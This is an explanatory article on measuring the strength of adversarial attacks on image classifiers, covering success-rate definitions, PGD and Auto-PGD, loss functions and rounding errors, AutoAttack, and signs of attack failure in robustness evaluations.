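# Measuring the strength of adversarial attacks on classifiers beyond success rate

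## What an attack does and what success rate counts

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a procedure that changes an input slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although its true label stays the same. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The familiar examples are photographs whose pixels change by amounts too small for a person to notice, but there are also attacks on malware detectors, audio models and systems that identify radio transmitters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three common reasons for studying robustness to such attacks: to defend a system against real attackers, to estimate a model's worst-case behavior, which random testing seldom reaches, and to measure how far machine perception falls short of human perception.

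Researchers mostly compare attacks by attack success rate, the share of inputs that an attack turns into errors under stated limits. The rate is easy to compute, but its denominator varies between papers, and it counts a narrow error the same as a large one.

### Scores, loss and distance

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the true class. It is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the average loss. Many attacks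 instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the input to raise the loss.

The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, and the points where it is zero form the decision boundary. If the true class scores 2 and two others score 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the loss is 0.41 and the margin is 1. The loss usually falls as the margin rises, but the two are not interchangeable. With two classes, a loss above ln 2 (about 0.69) always means an error, but with ten classes the answer can be correct at a loss of 0.92, as when the true class has probability 0.4 and the other nine share the rest equally.

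A perturbation is the change an attack makes to the input, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ0 norm is the number of coordinates that change, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. A perturbation of (−0.12, −0.16) has size 2 in ℓ0, 0.28 in ℓ1, 0.20 in ℓ2 and 0.16 in ℓ∞. The budget, ε, is the largest size allowed. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice for images, allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. Anyone who sets such a budget assumes that changes this small do not alter the true label.

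### Goal and access

An attacker wants a large error and a small perturbation, but these goals conflict. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, sorts attacks by how they resolve the conflict. A fixed-budget attack makes the loss as large as it can while keeping the perturbation within a budget ε. A minimum-norm attack makes the perturbation as small as it can while still causing the classifier to mislabel the input. Carlini and colleagues give a measure of robustness for each goal. For the fixed-budget goal, it is the worst loss within the budget, averaged over inputs. For the minimum-norm goal, it is the average or median distance to the nearest adversarial example.

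Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the classifier. With white-box access, the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to a small change in each input coordinate. Without it, the attacker may compute gradients on a substitute model and hope the result also fools the real classifier, or may query the real classifier and use its scores or only its labels. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, classify the attacks they tested by both access and the previous distinction, and an attack's category under one does not determine its category under the other.

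| What the attacker uses | Most loss within a budget | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the classifier itself | FGSM (one gradient step), BIM (many small steps) | DeepFool, C&W (Carlini and Wagner's method) |
| Gradients of a substitute model | FGSM, BIM, and the variants MIM and DIM, which aim at better transfer | none in the benchmark |
| Scores | NES and SPSA (gradient estimates from random samples) | ZOO (gradient estimates one coordinate at a time) |
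| Labels alone | none in the benchmark | Boundary (a random walk along the decision boundary), Evolutionary |

An attack can therefore be both gradient-based and minimum-norm. Of the 22 gradient-based attacks that Cinà and colleagues list, 15 are minimum-norm. DeepFool, a typical case, uses gradients to approximate the decision boundary by a flat surface, computes the shortest step across that surface, and repeats until the label changes. An attack's goal can also change with its settings. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the standard fixed-budget attack, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) used it to search for small perturbations by setting the budget so high that it had no effect, taking very small steps, and stopping at the first error.

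### The formula and its denominators

Consider an untargeted attack, one for which any wrong label will do. Dong and colleagues define its success rate as

success rate = (inputs classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) / (inputs classified correctly before it).

*SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on the audio input of models that also take video and text, uses the same restriction so that the model's ordinary mistakes don't inflate the success rate. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) instead counts every test signal with a wrong label after the attack and divides by the total number of test signals. Dong and colleagues switch to dividing by all inputs for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label.

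Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 inputs right, and an attack turns 600 of those into errors while the 200 inputs that were already misclassified stay wrong. The success rate is 75% over the inputs that were originally classified correctly and 80% over all inputs. An attack that changed nothing would score 20% over all inputs.

The term a paper uses doesn't show which version it measures. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar target recognition, uses "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" interchangeably for the first version. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) defines the fooling rate as the share of images whose predicted label changes at all, which counts an attack as successful even when it happens to correct a mistake.

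The result of even a large experiment can depend on which images the success rate counts. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran 3,500 combinations of attack, budget, model and medical image set, and found almost no correlation between success rate and the ℓ2 size of the perturbation (r = 0.03). The average success rate of transfer attacks on convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the ℓ∞ budget grew to sixteen times its smallest value. They conclude that success rate and perturbation size capture different things. That is surely right in general, but the nearly constant success rate is weak evidence for it, because they counted every misclassified image as a success and used models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, without fitting them to the medical labels. Such models probably misclassify many of the images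 before any attack, and those images can count as successes at any budget.

Robust accuracy describes the same events from the defender's side, as the share of all inputs still classified correctly under attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who attack only the inputs that the classifier first got right, state the link:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. When the success rate covers all inputs, as Cinà and colleagues use it, robust accuracy is one minus the success rate. The two versions are equal only if the classifier makes no errors on clean inputs.

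A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, so it does not depend on which attack is used. *RobustBlack* (2024) explains that computing it exactly is generally intractable, so an attack gives only an upper bound, and a stronger attack gives a tighter one. A low success rate may mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack is weak. AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, tightens the bound by counting an input as broken if any of the four succeeds on it.

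### Estimating success without the originals

The restricted success rate requires each input in both its clean and its attacked form, and sometimes only the second exists. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, met this problem when they tested 36 image classifiers. One of their test sets, ImageNet-R, holds 30,000 paintings, sketches and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, and a painting has no clean original. They used ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes as a substitute clean set and worked from two accuracies:

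estimated success rate = (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy) / clean accuracy.

For 19 other attacks, they had the clean and attacked versions of every image and could check the estimate against the true rate. Over the 684 comparisons (36 models times 19 attacks), the estimate was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93. This happens because the classifier gets some inputs wrong at first but right under attack. These inputs raise the attacked accuracy without reducing the number of successes. If they make up a share r of all inputs, the estimate is too low by r divided by the clean accuracy. In the example above, 30 such inputs among the 1,000 would lower the estimate from 75% to 71.25%.

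Zimmerli and colleagues found that the estimate still ranked the models consistently, so it is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how vulnerable any one of them is. ImageNet-R adds further uncertainty because the paintings and the photographs are different pictures and may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to style.

### Three successes on one input

Even with an agreed denominator, the success rate records only whether the attack succeeded on each input. A linear classifier with two input coordinates shows how much this can leave out. Let its score be s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, with label +1 when s is positive and −1 when it is negative. Take an input with s = 1 and true label +1. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)), is the cross-entropy of a two-class classifier with scores s and 0, so the margin is s. Before any attack, the loss is 0.31.

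The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so moving straight against it lowers the score by 5 for each unit of ℓ2 distance. The boundary is therefore 1/5 = 0.2 away, and the perturbation that reaches it is (−0.12, −0.16). An ideal minimum-norm attack stops there, or just past it, with a loss of 0.69. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.5 moves further in the same direction and brings the score to 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. No other perturbation of that size lowers the score more. An attacker who sees only labels cannot compute the direction and must find it by trial. Suppose this search ends on the same line at a distance of 0.23, slightly past the boundary.

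| Attack | ℓ2 distance | Score | Loss | Success at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | no |
| Minimum-norm | just over 0.20 | just under 0 | 0.69 | yes |
| Label-only search | 0.23 | −0.15 | 0.77 | yes |
| Fixed-budget | 0.50 | −1.5 | 1.70 | yes |

All three attacks have a success rate of 100% at this budget, although one leaves the two classes almost tied and another produces a wrong label with high confidence. At a budget of 0.21, the label-only result would count as a failure, but the minimum-norm result would still count as a success. The distance to the boundary also depends on the norm. In ℓ∞ it is 1/7, or about 0.14, because both coordinates can move by the full amount at once. In ℓ1 it is 0.25, and the shortest route is to change x₂ alone.

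### What the rate leaves out

Success rate omits distance as well as loss. In an early test on real images, *ASP* (Yu, Dong and Chen, 2018) compared attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits. BIM succeeded on 99.0% of inputs and DeepFool on 98.9%, but BIM changed the images by 13.64% of their total pixel value and DeepFool by 3.41%, a quarter as much. A robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget, shows such differences, which a result at a single budget hides.

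Success rate also doesn't measure how many iterations or queries an attack needs. Dong and colleagues compare two defences whose accuracy falls to zero, one after 10 iterations of an attack and the other after 100. The second resists better, though the final success rates are equal. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) plots model accuracy, or the median perturbation size, against the number of queries.

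The formula also assumes that the attack's output is a valid input. An image file cannot hold a pixel brighter than the maximum, and a malicious program must still do its harm after the attack alters it. Checking only the label would count outputs that break either rule as successes.

Attacks also differ in how much a defender can observe. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) proposes a second success rate that counts only the successes missed by a detector, which is a defence that tries to recognise and reject adversarial inputs. If an attack succeeds on 90% of all inputs and the detector misses a tenth of those successes, the second rate is 9%. A defender who keeps records may also have the queries the attacker sent while searching for an adversarial example. A label-only search can send thousands of queries, whereas an attacker who computes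 gradients on a private copy of the model needs to send only the finished example.

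## Attacks that raise the loss within a fixed budget

The feasible set of a fixed-budget attack contains all inputs within a distance ε of the original whose coordinates stay in their valid range. The highest loss in this set is usually impossible to compute exactly, so the attack uses gradients to increase the loss over a fixed number of iterations. The number of errors it finds depends on the search method and the loss function. Researchers have worked on both, and on some classifiers the choice of loss matters far more.

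### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, reduces each entry to its sign, and moves every coordinate by the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

If the loss were linear in the input, no perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget would raise it more than FGSM's. The same is true for the linear classifier of the previous section, with score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b and s = 1 before the attack. Raising either coordinate lowers the loss, so both gradient signs are negative. With ε = 0.2, FGSM subtracts 0.2 from each coordinate, the score falls by 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 to −0.4, and the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.91. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.

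In a neural network, the gradient at the start of an attack step may no longer hold at the end of it. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, examined a small classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Many of its units are ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and then contribute nothing to the gradient. Others are max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several inputs. An FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs on or off and changed which input 20.6% of the max-pooling units passed on. The attack had therefore used the gradient of what was, in effect, a somewhat different network from the one that classified the attacked image.

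Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. It starts at the original input or at a random point of the feasible set, and repeats

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) ),

where η is the step size and P is the projection onto the feasible set. Under an ℓ∞ budget the projection clips each coordinate separately. With ε = 8/255, or 0.031, a pixel that began at 0.50 may range from 0.469 to 0.531. If a step would take it to 0.54, the projection puts it back at 0.531. A pixel that began at 0.98 must stop at 1. Under an ℓ2 budget, a perturbation that has grown too long shrinks back to length ε. The ℓ1 projection has no such simple rule.

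The step size must suit the number of iterations. With a step of ε/10, a coordinate needs ten moves in the same direction to get from its original value to its limit, so a five-iteration attack that starts from the original input cannot use its full budget. Very large steps make coordinates jump back and forth between their limits. Different starting points can lead to different local maxima, so evaluators often restart PGD several times and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. Five restarts of 100 iterations require 500 gradient computations per input.

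Too few iterations can also make one classifier look better than another. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with an excessive penalty on large weights and another without any penalty. After five PGD iterations, the penalized network kept 7.11% of its accuracy on attacked inputs and the other kept 0.12%. After 100 iterations, the penalized network was also below 0.1%, so the penalty had slowed the attack without making the network robust.

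### Auto-PGD

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein attribute several of PGD's failures to its fixed step size. One step size is seldom right for the whole run, and PGD does not adjust it for the number of iterations left or when the loss stops rising. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), requires the user to set only the number of iterations.

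The step size begins at 2ε. Under ℓ∞ this is the full width of a coordinate's permitted range, so the early steps can carry a coordinate from one limit to the other. In each iteration APGD computes the point z that ordinary PGD would reach, moves three quarters of the way towards it, adds a quarter of its own previous move, and projects again:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 (z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) ).

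APGD decides at set checkpoints whether to halve the step size. In a 100-iteration run, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, which leaves a long period for exploration first and shorter gaps later. APGD halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, so at least 17 of the first 22 moves must raise it to avoid a halving under this rule. It also halves the step if the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After a halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. At the end, APGD returns the point with the highest loss it found.

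Croce and Hein compared the two methods on adversarially trained classifiers of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 1,000 test inputs each. PGD had the same momentum term as APGD and ran for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. APGD ran with limits from 25 to 1,000 iterations. It reached a higher average cross-entropy loss than PGD at every limit, and a lower robust accuracy in almost every case. PGD's loss levelled off early at every step size. With a higher limit, APGD's loss rose more slowly but finished higher, because it spent longer taking large steps. Croce and Hein plotted these losses but did not tabulate them, so there is no single figure for the advantage in loss. They did give figures for robust accuracy, but these depend heavily on which loss the attack maximizes.

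### Three losses and a rounding error

Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the logits, y for the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits. The usual losses are

cross-entropy = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σ e^(zᵢ)

margin loss = −z_y + max z_i, over the classes i other than y

difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), over the same classes.

The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Papers often call it the C&W loss, after Carlini and Wagner. Croce and Hein devised the DLR loss to keep that property without depending on the scale of the logits. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input.

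Suppose the logits are (20, 0, −1) and the first class is true. The cross-entropy is 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, the margin loss is −20 and the DLR loss is −20/21, or about −0.95. Doubling every logit does not change the classifier's decisions or the DLR loss, but it doubles the margin loss to −40 and reduces the cross-entropy to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Such small losses cause trouble because of how computers store numbers. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

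(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the classes i other than y.

In the example, the wrong classes have probabilities of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ and 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the true class has the rest. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, has no number between 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1. The true class's probability is much closer to 1 than that, so the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and p_y − 1 becomes zero. The two small probabilities aren't rounded to zero, because the format can represent numbers down to about 10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient still pushes the wrong classes' scores up but no longer pushes the true class's score down.

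This can reverse the attack's direction. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the true class's logit at a rate of 1 and each of the other logits at a rate of 0.5. The exact derivative of the loss is −2.8 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.5 × 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ = −1.4 × 10⁻⁹, so the attack should darken the pixel. After rounding, the derivative is +1.4 × 10⁻⁹. A sign step uses only the derivative's sign, so it brightens the pixel by the full step and widens the true class's lead.

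With two classes, this rounding begins at a margin of about 17. Yu and Xu calculate in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* that at a margin of about 103 the small probabilities also round to zero and the attack stops making progress. In the example, the gradient of the margin loss is ∇z₂ − ∇z₁, which contains no exponentials and does not shrink as the margin grows.

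In one CIFAR-10 defence, the top logits often differ by thousands. When Croce and Hein ran PGD on it with the cross-entropy loss, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the classifier's decisions, made the same attack much more effective. In their larger comparison, the network's robust accuracy under APGD was 78.94% with the cross-entropy loss and about 40% with the margin loss.

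That comparison covered 43 models and used 100 iterations and five restarts for every attack. It included six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at each of three step sizes. The table gives average robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For PGD, it shows the version that was most often the best of the six.

| Loss | PGD | APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six PGD versions |
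|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Replacing PGD with APGD gains between one and two points on average, or slightly less with cross-entropy. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses gains between four and six. These gains are very uneven across networks. Three of the 43 networks account for about three quarters of the gain from switching APGD to the margin loss, and on one widely used adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy is the best of the three losses. Changing the loss helps much more when the original evaluation was badly wrong than when it was sound.

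APGD does not always beat plain PGD. On a CIFAR-10 network with a defence called feature scattering, plain PGD with cross-entropy left 67.38% robust accuracy with a step of ε/10 and 57.31% with a step of 2ε, while APGD left 62.03%. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences distort the loss so much that huge steps, in effect a partly informed random search, work better than smaller ones. A constraint-relaxation attack from 2025, which its developers tested on 105 models, also widens the search by temporarily loosening the budget.

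### What AutoAttack combines

AutoAttack combines four attacks because a single one can fail badly on some classifiers. The first is APGD with cross-entropy loss. The second is APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, run once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original input. The third is FAB, a minimum-norm attack that also uses nine targets. These three use gradients, and each run lasts 100 iterations. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's scores and tries random changes to square patches, for up to 5,000 queries.

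For each attack in AutoAttack, Croce and Hein recorded how far it fell short of the best attack on the model where it did worst. The gap was under 12 percentage points for APGD with targeted DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original publication for all but one of 49 models without random components, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. It reduced the feature-scattering network's robust accuracy to 36.64%, far below the result of any PGD run with cross-entropy.

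### Repairing the loss

Very small losses are common in ordinary networks as well. Training without a penalty on large weights can widen the gaps between logits, and Lee and Chandrakasan found that many of the inputs on which FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. They instead computed the loss for the second most likely class, which is large enough to give a usable gradient, and moved the input towards that class. They did this only for inputs on which the ordinary attack had failed, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

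On a small CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, a common training aid that rescales values inside the network, the repair lowered accuracy from 28.66% to 9.93% under FGSM and from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD. On a larger network for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 19.78% to 3.36% under FGSM and from 2.02% to 0.40% under PGD. The FGSM figures slightly overstate the benefit of the repair because FGSM has no random start, so the repaired version gets a second attempt that the original lacks. The PGD comparison is fairer because Lee and Chandrakasan gave ordinary PGD as many starts as the repaired version. The PGD drops are mostly small in absolute terms because ordinary PGD had already left these networks with little accuracy.

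Yu and Xu took a more general approach in 2023. Their loss, MIFPE, is cross-entropy on rescaled logits:

MIFPE = cross-entropy of (T · z / Δ), with Δ = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎,

where z₍₂₎ is the second-largest logit. The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient, and T is about 1. Whatever the classifier's scale, the top two logits then differ by T. In the example, (20, 0, −1) becomes (1, 0, −0.05), the probabilities become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.20, and all three parts of the gradient have a sensible size.

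In tests using 100 iterations of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size, the MIFPE loss produced lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, margin loss or DLR on every model in the main comparison. The gains varied across three of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
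| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |

The lowest known values come from ensembles that run at least 4,900 iterations. MIFPE gets very close to them with about a fiftieth as many, though on some MNIST networks its values are still several points higher.

Yu and Xu attribute the gains to smaller rounding errors. This is convincing for the first network in the table, but I doubt it is the whole explanation for the others. In their experiments, the gap between the top two logits stays below 10 in the TRADES network and below 1 in the hypersphere one, far below the range where the true-class term disappears. When they repeated PGD on the TRADES network in half, single and double precision, robust accuracy hardly changed, although double precision makes rounding errors hundreds of millions of times smaller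 than single precision does. Some of the improvement may well come from another effect of rescaling, which changes how strongly the gradient favours one wrong class over another. In the original example, the second class gets 2.7 times the weight of the third, but after rescaling the two are almost equal. In the hypersphere network, rescaling instead concentrates the gradient on the wrong classes with the highest logits.

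Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed T by a value computed afresh in each iteration. While the input is still correctly classified, they choose the T that maximises

(T/Δ) · (1 − p),

where p is the top class's probability after rescaling. This expression multiplies the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two logits. Making it as large as possible minimises the worst-case rounding error relative to it. With two classes the best T solves T = 1 + e^(−T), which gives about 1.28, so the earlier choice of 1 was already close. The results agree: most of the gains over MIFPE are below 0.1 percentage points, and on the two ImageNet models the new version is slightly worse. GAMA-PGD, a rival attack with the same number of iterations, beats it on four models.

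The Jitter loss handles scale differently, dividing the logits by the largest absolute value among them and multiplying by a constant α. With α = 10, both (20, 0, −1) and (0.2, 0, −0.01) become (10, 0, −0.5). This helps with classifiers whose logits are unusually small, which are also hard to attack because the softmax maps nearly equal logits to nearly equal probabilities and the loss barely changes between iterations. Jitter also adds noise to the classifier's output. Attacks without a chosen target tend to push inputs towards the same few wrong classes, and the noise directs them towards others. A further term reduces the size of the perturbation. In tests on 30 models, attacks with Jitter succeeded more often than the earlier attacks on every model, by up to 11.8 percentage points, and their perturbations had on average a norm less than a quarter as large. Comparing success rates alone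 would miss this reduction in perturbation size, which is possible because a fixed-budget attack does not have to use its whole budget.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, wanted a single attack cheap enough for very large test sets, since AutoAttack can take longer to run than the classifier took to train. Their Probability Margin Attack climbs the difference between two probabilities,

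p_max − p_y,

where p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two familiar ones. The gradient that lowers the true class's log-probability has weight p_y, and the gradient that raises the leading wrong class's log-probability has weight p_max. The ordinary margin loss adds the same two gradients with equal weights. The attack first spends a quarter of its 100 iterations on only one half of the difference, either raising p_max or lowering p_y, and then climbs the whole.

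Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 of the most robust public models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and report that it consistently beat the existing single attacks. They then ran it on CC1M, a set of one million images they selected from a collection of captioned web pictures, and found that robustness there differed significantly from robustness on the standard ImageNet test images. However, the loss does not eliminate rounding errors. On the logits (20, 0, −1), its true-class term also rounds to zero in single precision. It probably does well on these models because adversarial training seldom produces such extreme logits.

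### A higher average loss with fewer errors

PGD can continue after the label changes, and each further iteration can raise the loss on an input that already counts as an error. With two classes, an input counts as an error once its cross-entropy loss exceeds 0.69, but the loss has no upper limit.

| Attack | Losses on the four inputs | Average loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.25 | 2 |
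| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.73 | 3 |

Attack A has more than four times the average loss but causes one fewer error, because its loss is concentrated on two inputs that were already misclassified.

With more classes, the same conflict can arise within a single run. The ten-class example of the previous section is correctly classified at a loss of 0.92. If the true class has probability 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, the classifier is wrong at a loss of only 0.80. An attack that keeps only the point with the highest cross-entropy would discard the misclassified point, so it has to store such points separately. The margin loss avoids this problem because its highest value in a run is positive whenever any point in the run is misclassified.

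The averages over 43 models are consistent with this account. APGD with cross-entropy maximizes the cross-entropy directly, yet it leaves 54.00% of inputs correctly classified, compared with 48.53% for APGD with DLR. These averages do not prove the account, because vanishing gradients explain part of the difference and Croce and Hein do not report the cross-entropy that their DLR runs reached.

Raising the loss on inputs that are already misclassified can still be useful. Some defences add random components to the classifier, so its output for the same input varies. If an adversarial example is just across the decision boundary, the classifier may label it correctly on the next run. Croce and Hein tested six classifiers with randomised defences, three of them at two budgets. In all nine tests, APGD with cross-entropy left a lower accuracy than APGD with DLR. In one test, it left 11.69%, while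 FAB, which returns points very near the boundary, left 63.07%.

### Signs that an attack has failed

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) examine the record of an attack's run to tell a failed attack from a robust classifier. They define six signs that the attack went wrong, each of which a program can check.

| Sign | Test |
|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error |
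| Unstable loss | At 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs from its starting value by 10% or more on average |
| Discarded success | The last point is correctly classified, but an earlier point of the run was an error |
| No convergence | The last ten iterations contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss |
| Failed transfer | The result fools the substitute model but not the real one |
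| Failure without a budget | The attack finds no error even when it may change the input without limit |

If the best loss so far rises from 0.4 to 2.0 during a run, and 0.03 of that rise comes in the last ten iterations, those iterations account for 0.03/1.6, or 1.9%, of the rise. By the convergence test, the attack then needs more iterations or a larger step. A smaller share would show only that this run has stopped improving, which does not guarantee that the attack has found a maximum.

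Some attack code discards a success by returning the last point of its run, even if an earlier point fooled the classifier. Pintor and colleagues found this programming fault in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries for adversarial examples. AutoAttack has a related fault. If it finds no misclassified point, it returns the original input, which spoils any test of whether the attack transfers to another model.

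They then repeated the evaluations of seven defences, most of which earlier work had already shown to be unsound, on 100 test inputs each. They first used the original attack settings, then fixed the problems the signs pointed to. The table gives robust accuracy, with the two versions of APGD for comparison.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
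| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

With 100 inputs, chance could explain differences of several points, but not differences this large. Each correction closely matches the failure it fixes. Defensive distillation trains a classifier to give extreme logits, so the softmax saturates as in the rounding example, and computing the loss directly from the logits solves the problem. The original attack on the diverse ensemble ran only ten PGD iterations, and running 100 defeated it completely. In k-Winners-Take-All, small changes to the input make the loss jump erratically, so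 the corrected attack averages the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the input to get a usable slope. It also keeps the successful points that the original attack had discarded on 23% of the inputs.

The JPEG defence compresses each image before classifying it, a step that has no useful gradient. The original evaluators ran DeepFool on the network without the compression, hoping that the results would transfer. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so a small disturbance can undo its effect. Pintor and colleagues replaced it with PGD, which is designed to cause confident errors, and computed gradients through an approximation of the compression. Because they made both changes at once, the fall from 74% to 1% does not show how much each contributed.

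The APGD columns show the risk of relying on one loss. Deep Neural Rejection tends to give nearly equal scores to unfamiliar inputs, which makes the denominator of DLR tiny and the loss useless, so cross-entropy works much better. DLR is the better choice against distillation. On k-Winners-Take-All and the JPEG defence, both versions are far weaker than the corrected attack, because an automatic step size cannot fix a noisy or missing gradient.

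Pintor and colleagues also applied APGD to six more recent defences, five of them from the public ranking RobustBench. On every one, the attack without a budget failed on at least two of ten inputs, and they conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. An attack without a budget could turn the input into a picture of something else, so errors certainly exist and the failures show that the search gets stuck. But they reveal little about how many errors the search misses within a budget of 8/255. One of the six is a CIFAR-10 network trained with additional unlabelled images, on which the attack without a budget failed for three or four inputs in ten. AutoAttack puts its robust accuracy at 59.53%, and MIFPE, which uses a different loss and a single short run, gives 59.72%. Gradient attacks with different losses could all get stuck on the same inputs, but AutoAttack includes an attack that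 uses no gradients, so the agreement suggests that any overstatement of this network's robust accuracy is small.

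## Attacks that look for the smallest misclassifying change

A minimum-norm attack searches for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖, such that the classifier mislabels x + δ and every coordinate of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

Finding the smallest misclassifying change is harder than raising the loss within a budget. PGD can enforce a budget by projection because the set of inputs within ε of the original has a simple shape, but the set of misclassified inputs does not, so an attack cannot simply project onto it. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that the problem is NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier. Exact solvers exist for ReLU networks, but they require far too much computation on large ones.

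Attacks approximate the smallest misclassifying change, and they can overestimate its size but not underestimate it. A valid misclassified input at distance 0.3 proves that the smallest distance is at most 0.3, but a closer one may exist. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that different attacks, or the same attack with different settings, can return different distances for the same input. The shortest of these is always the best estimate.

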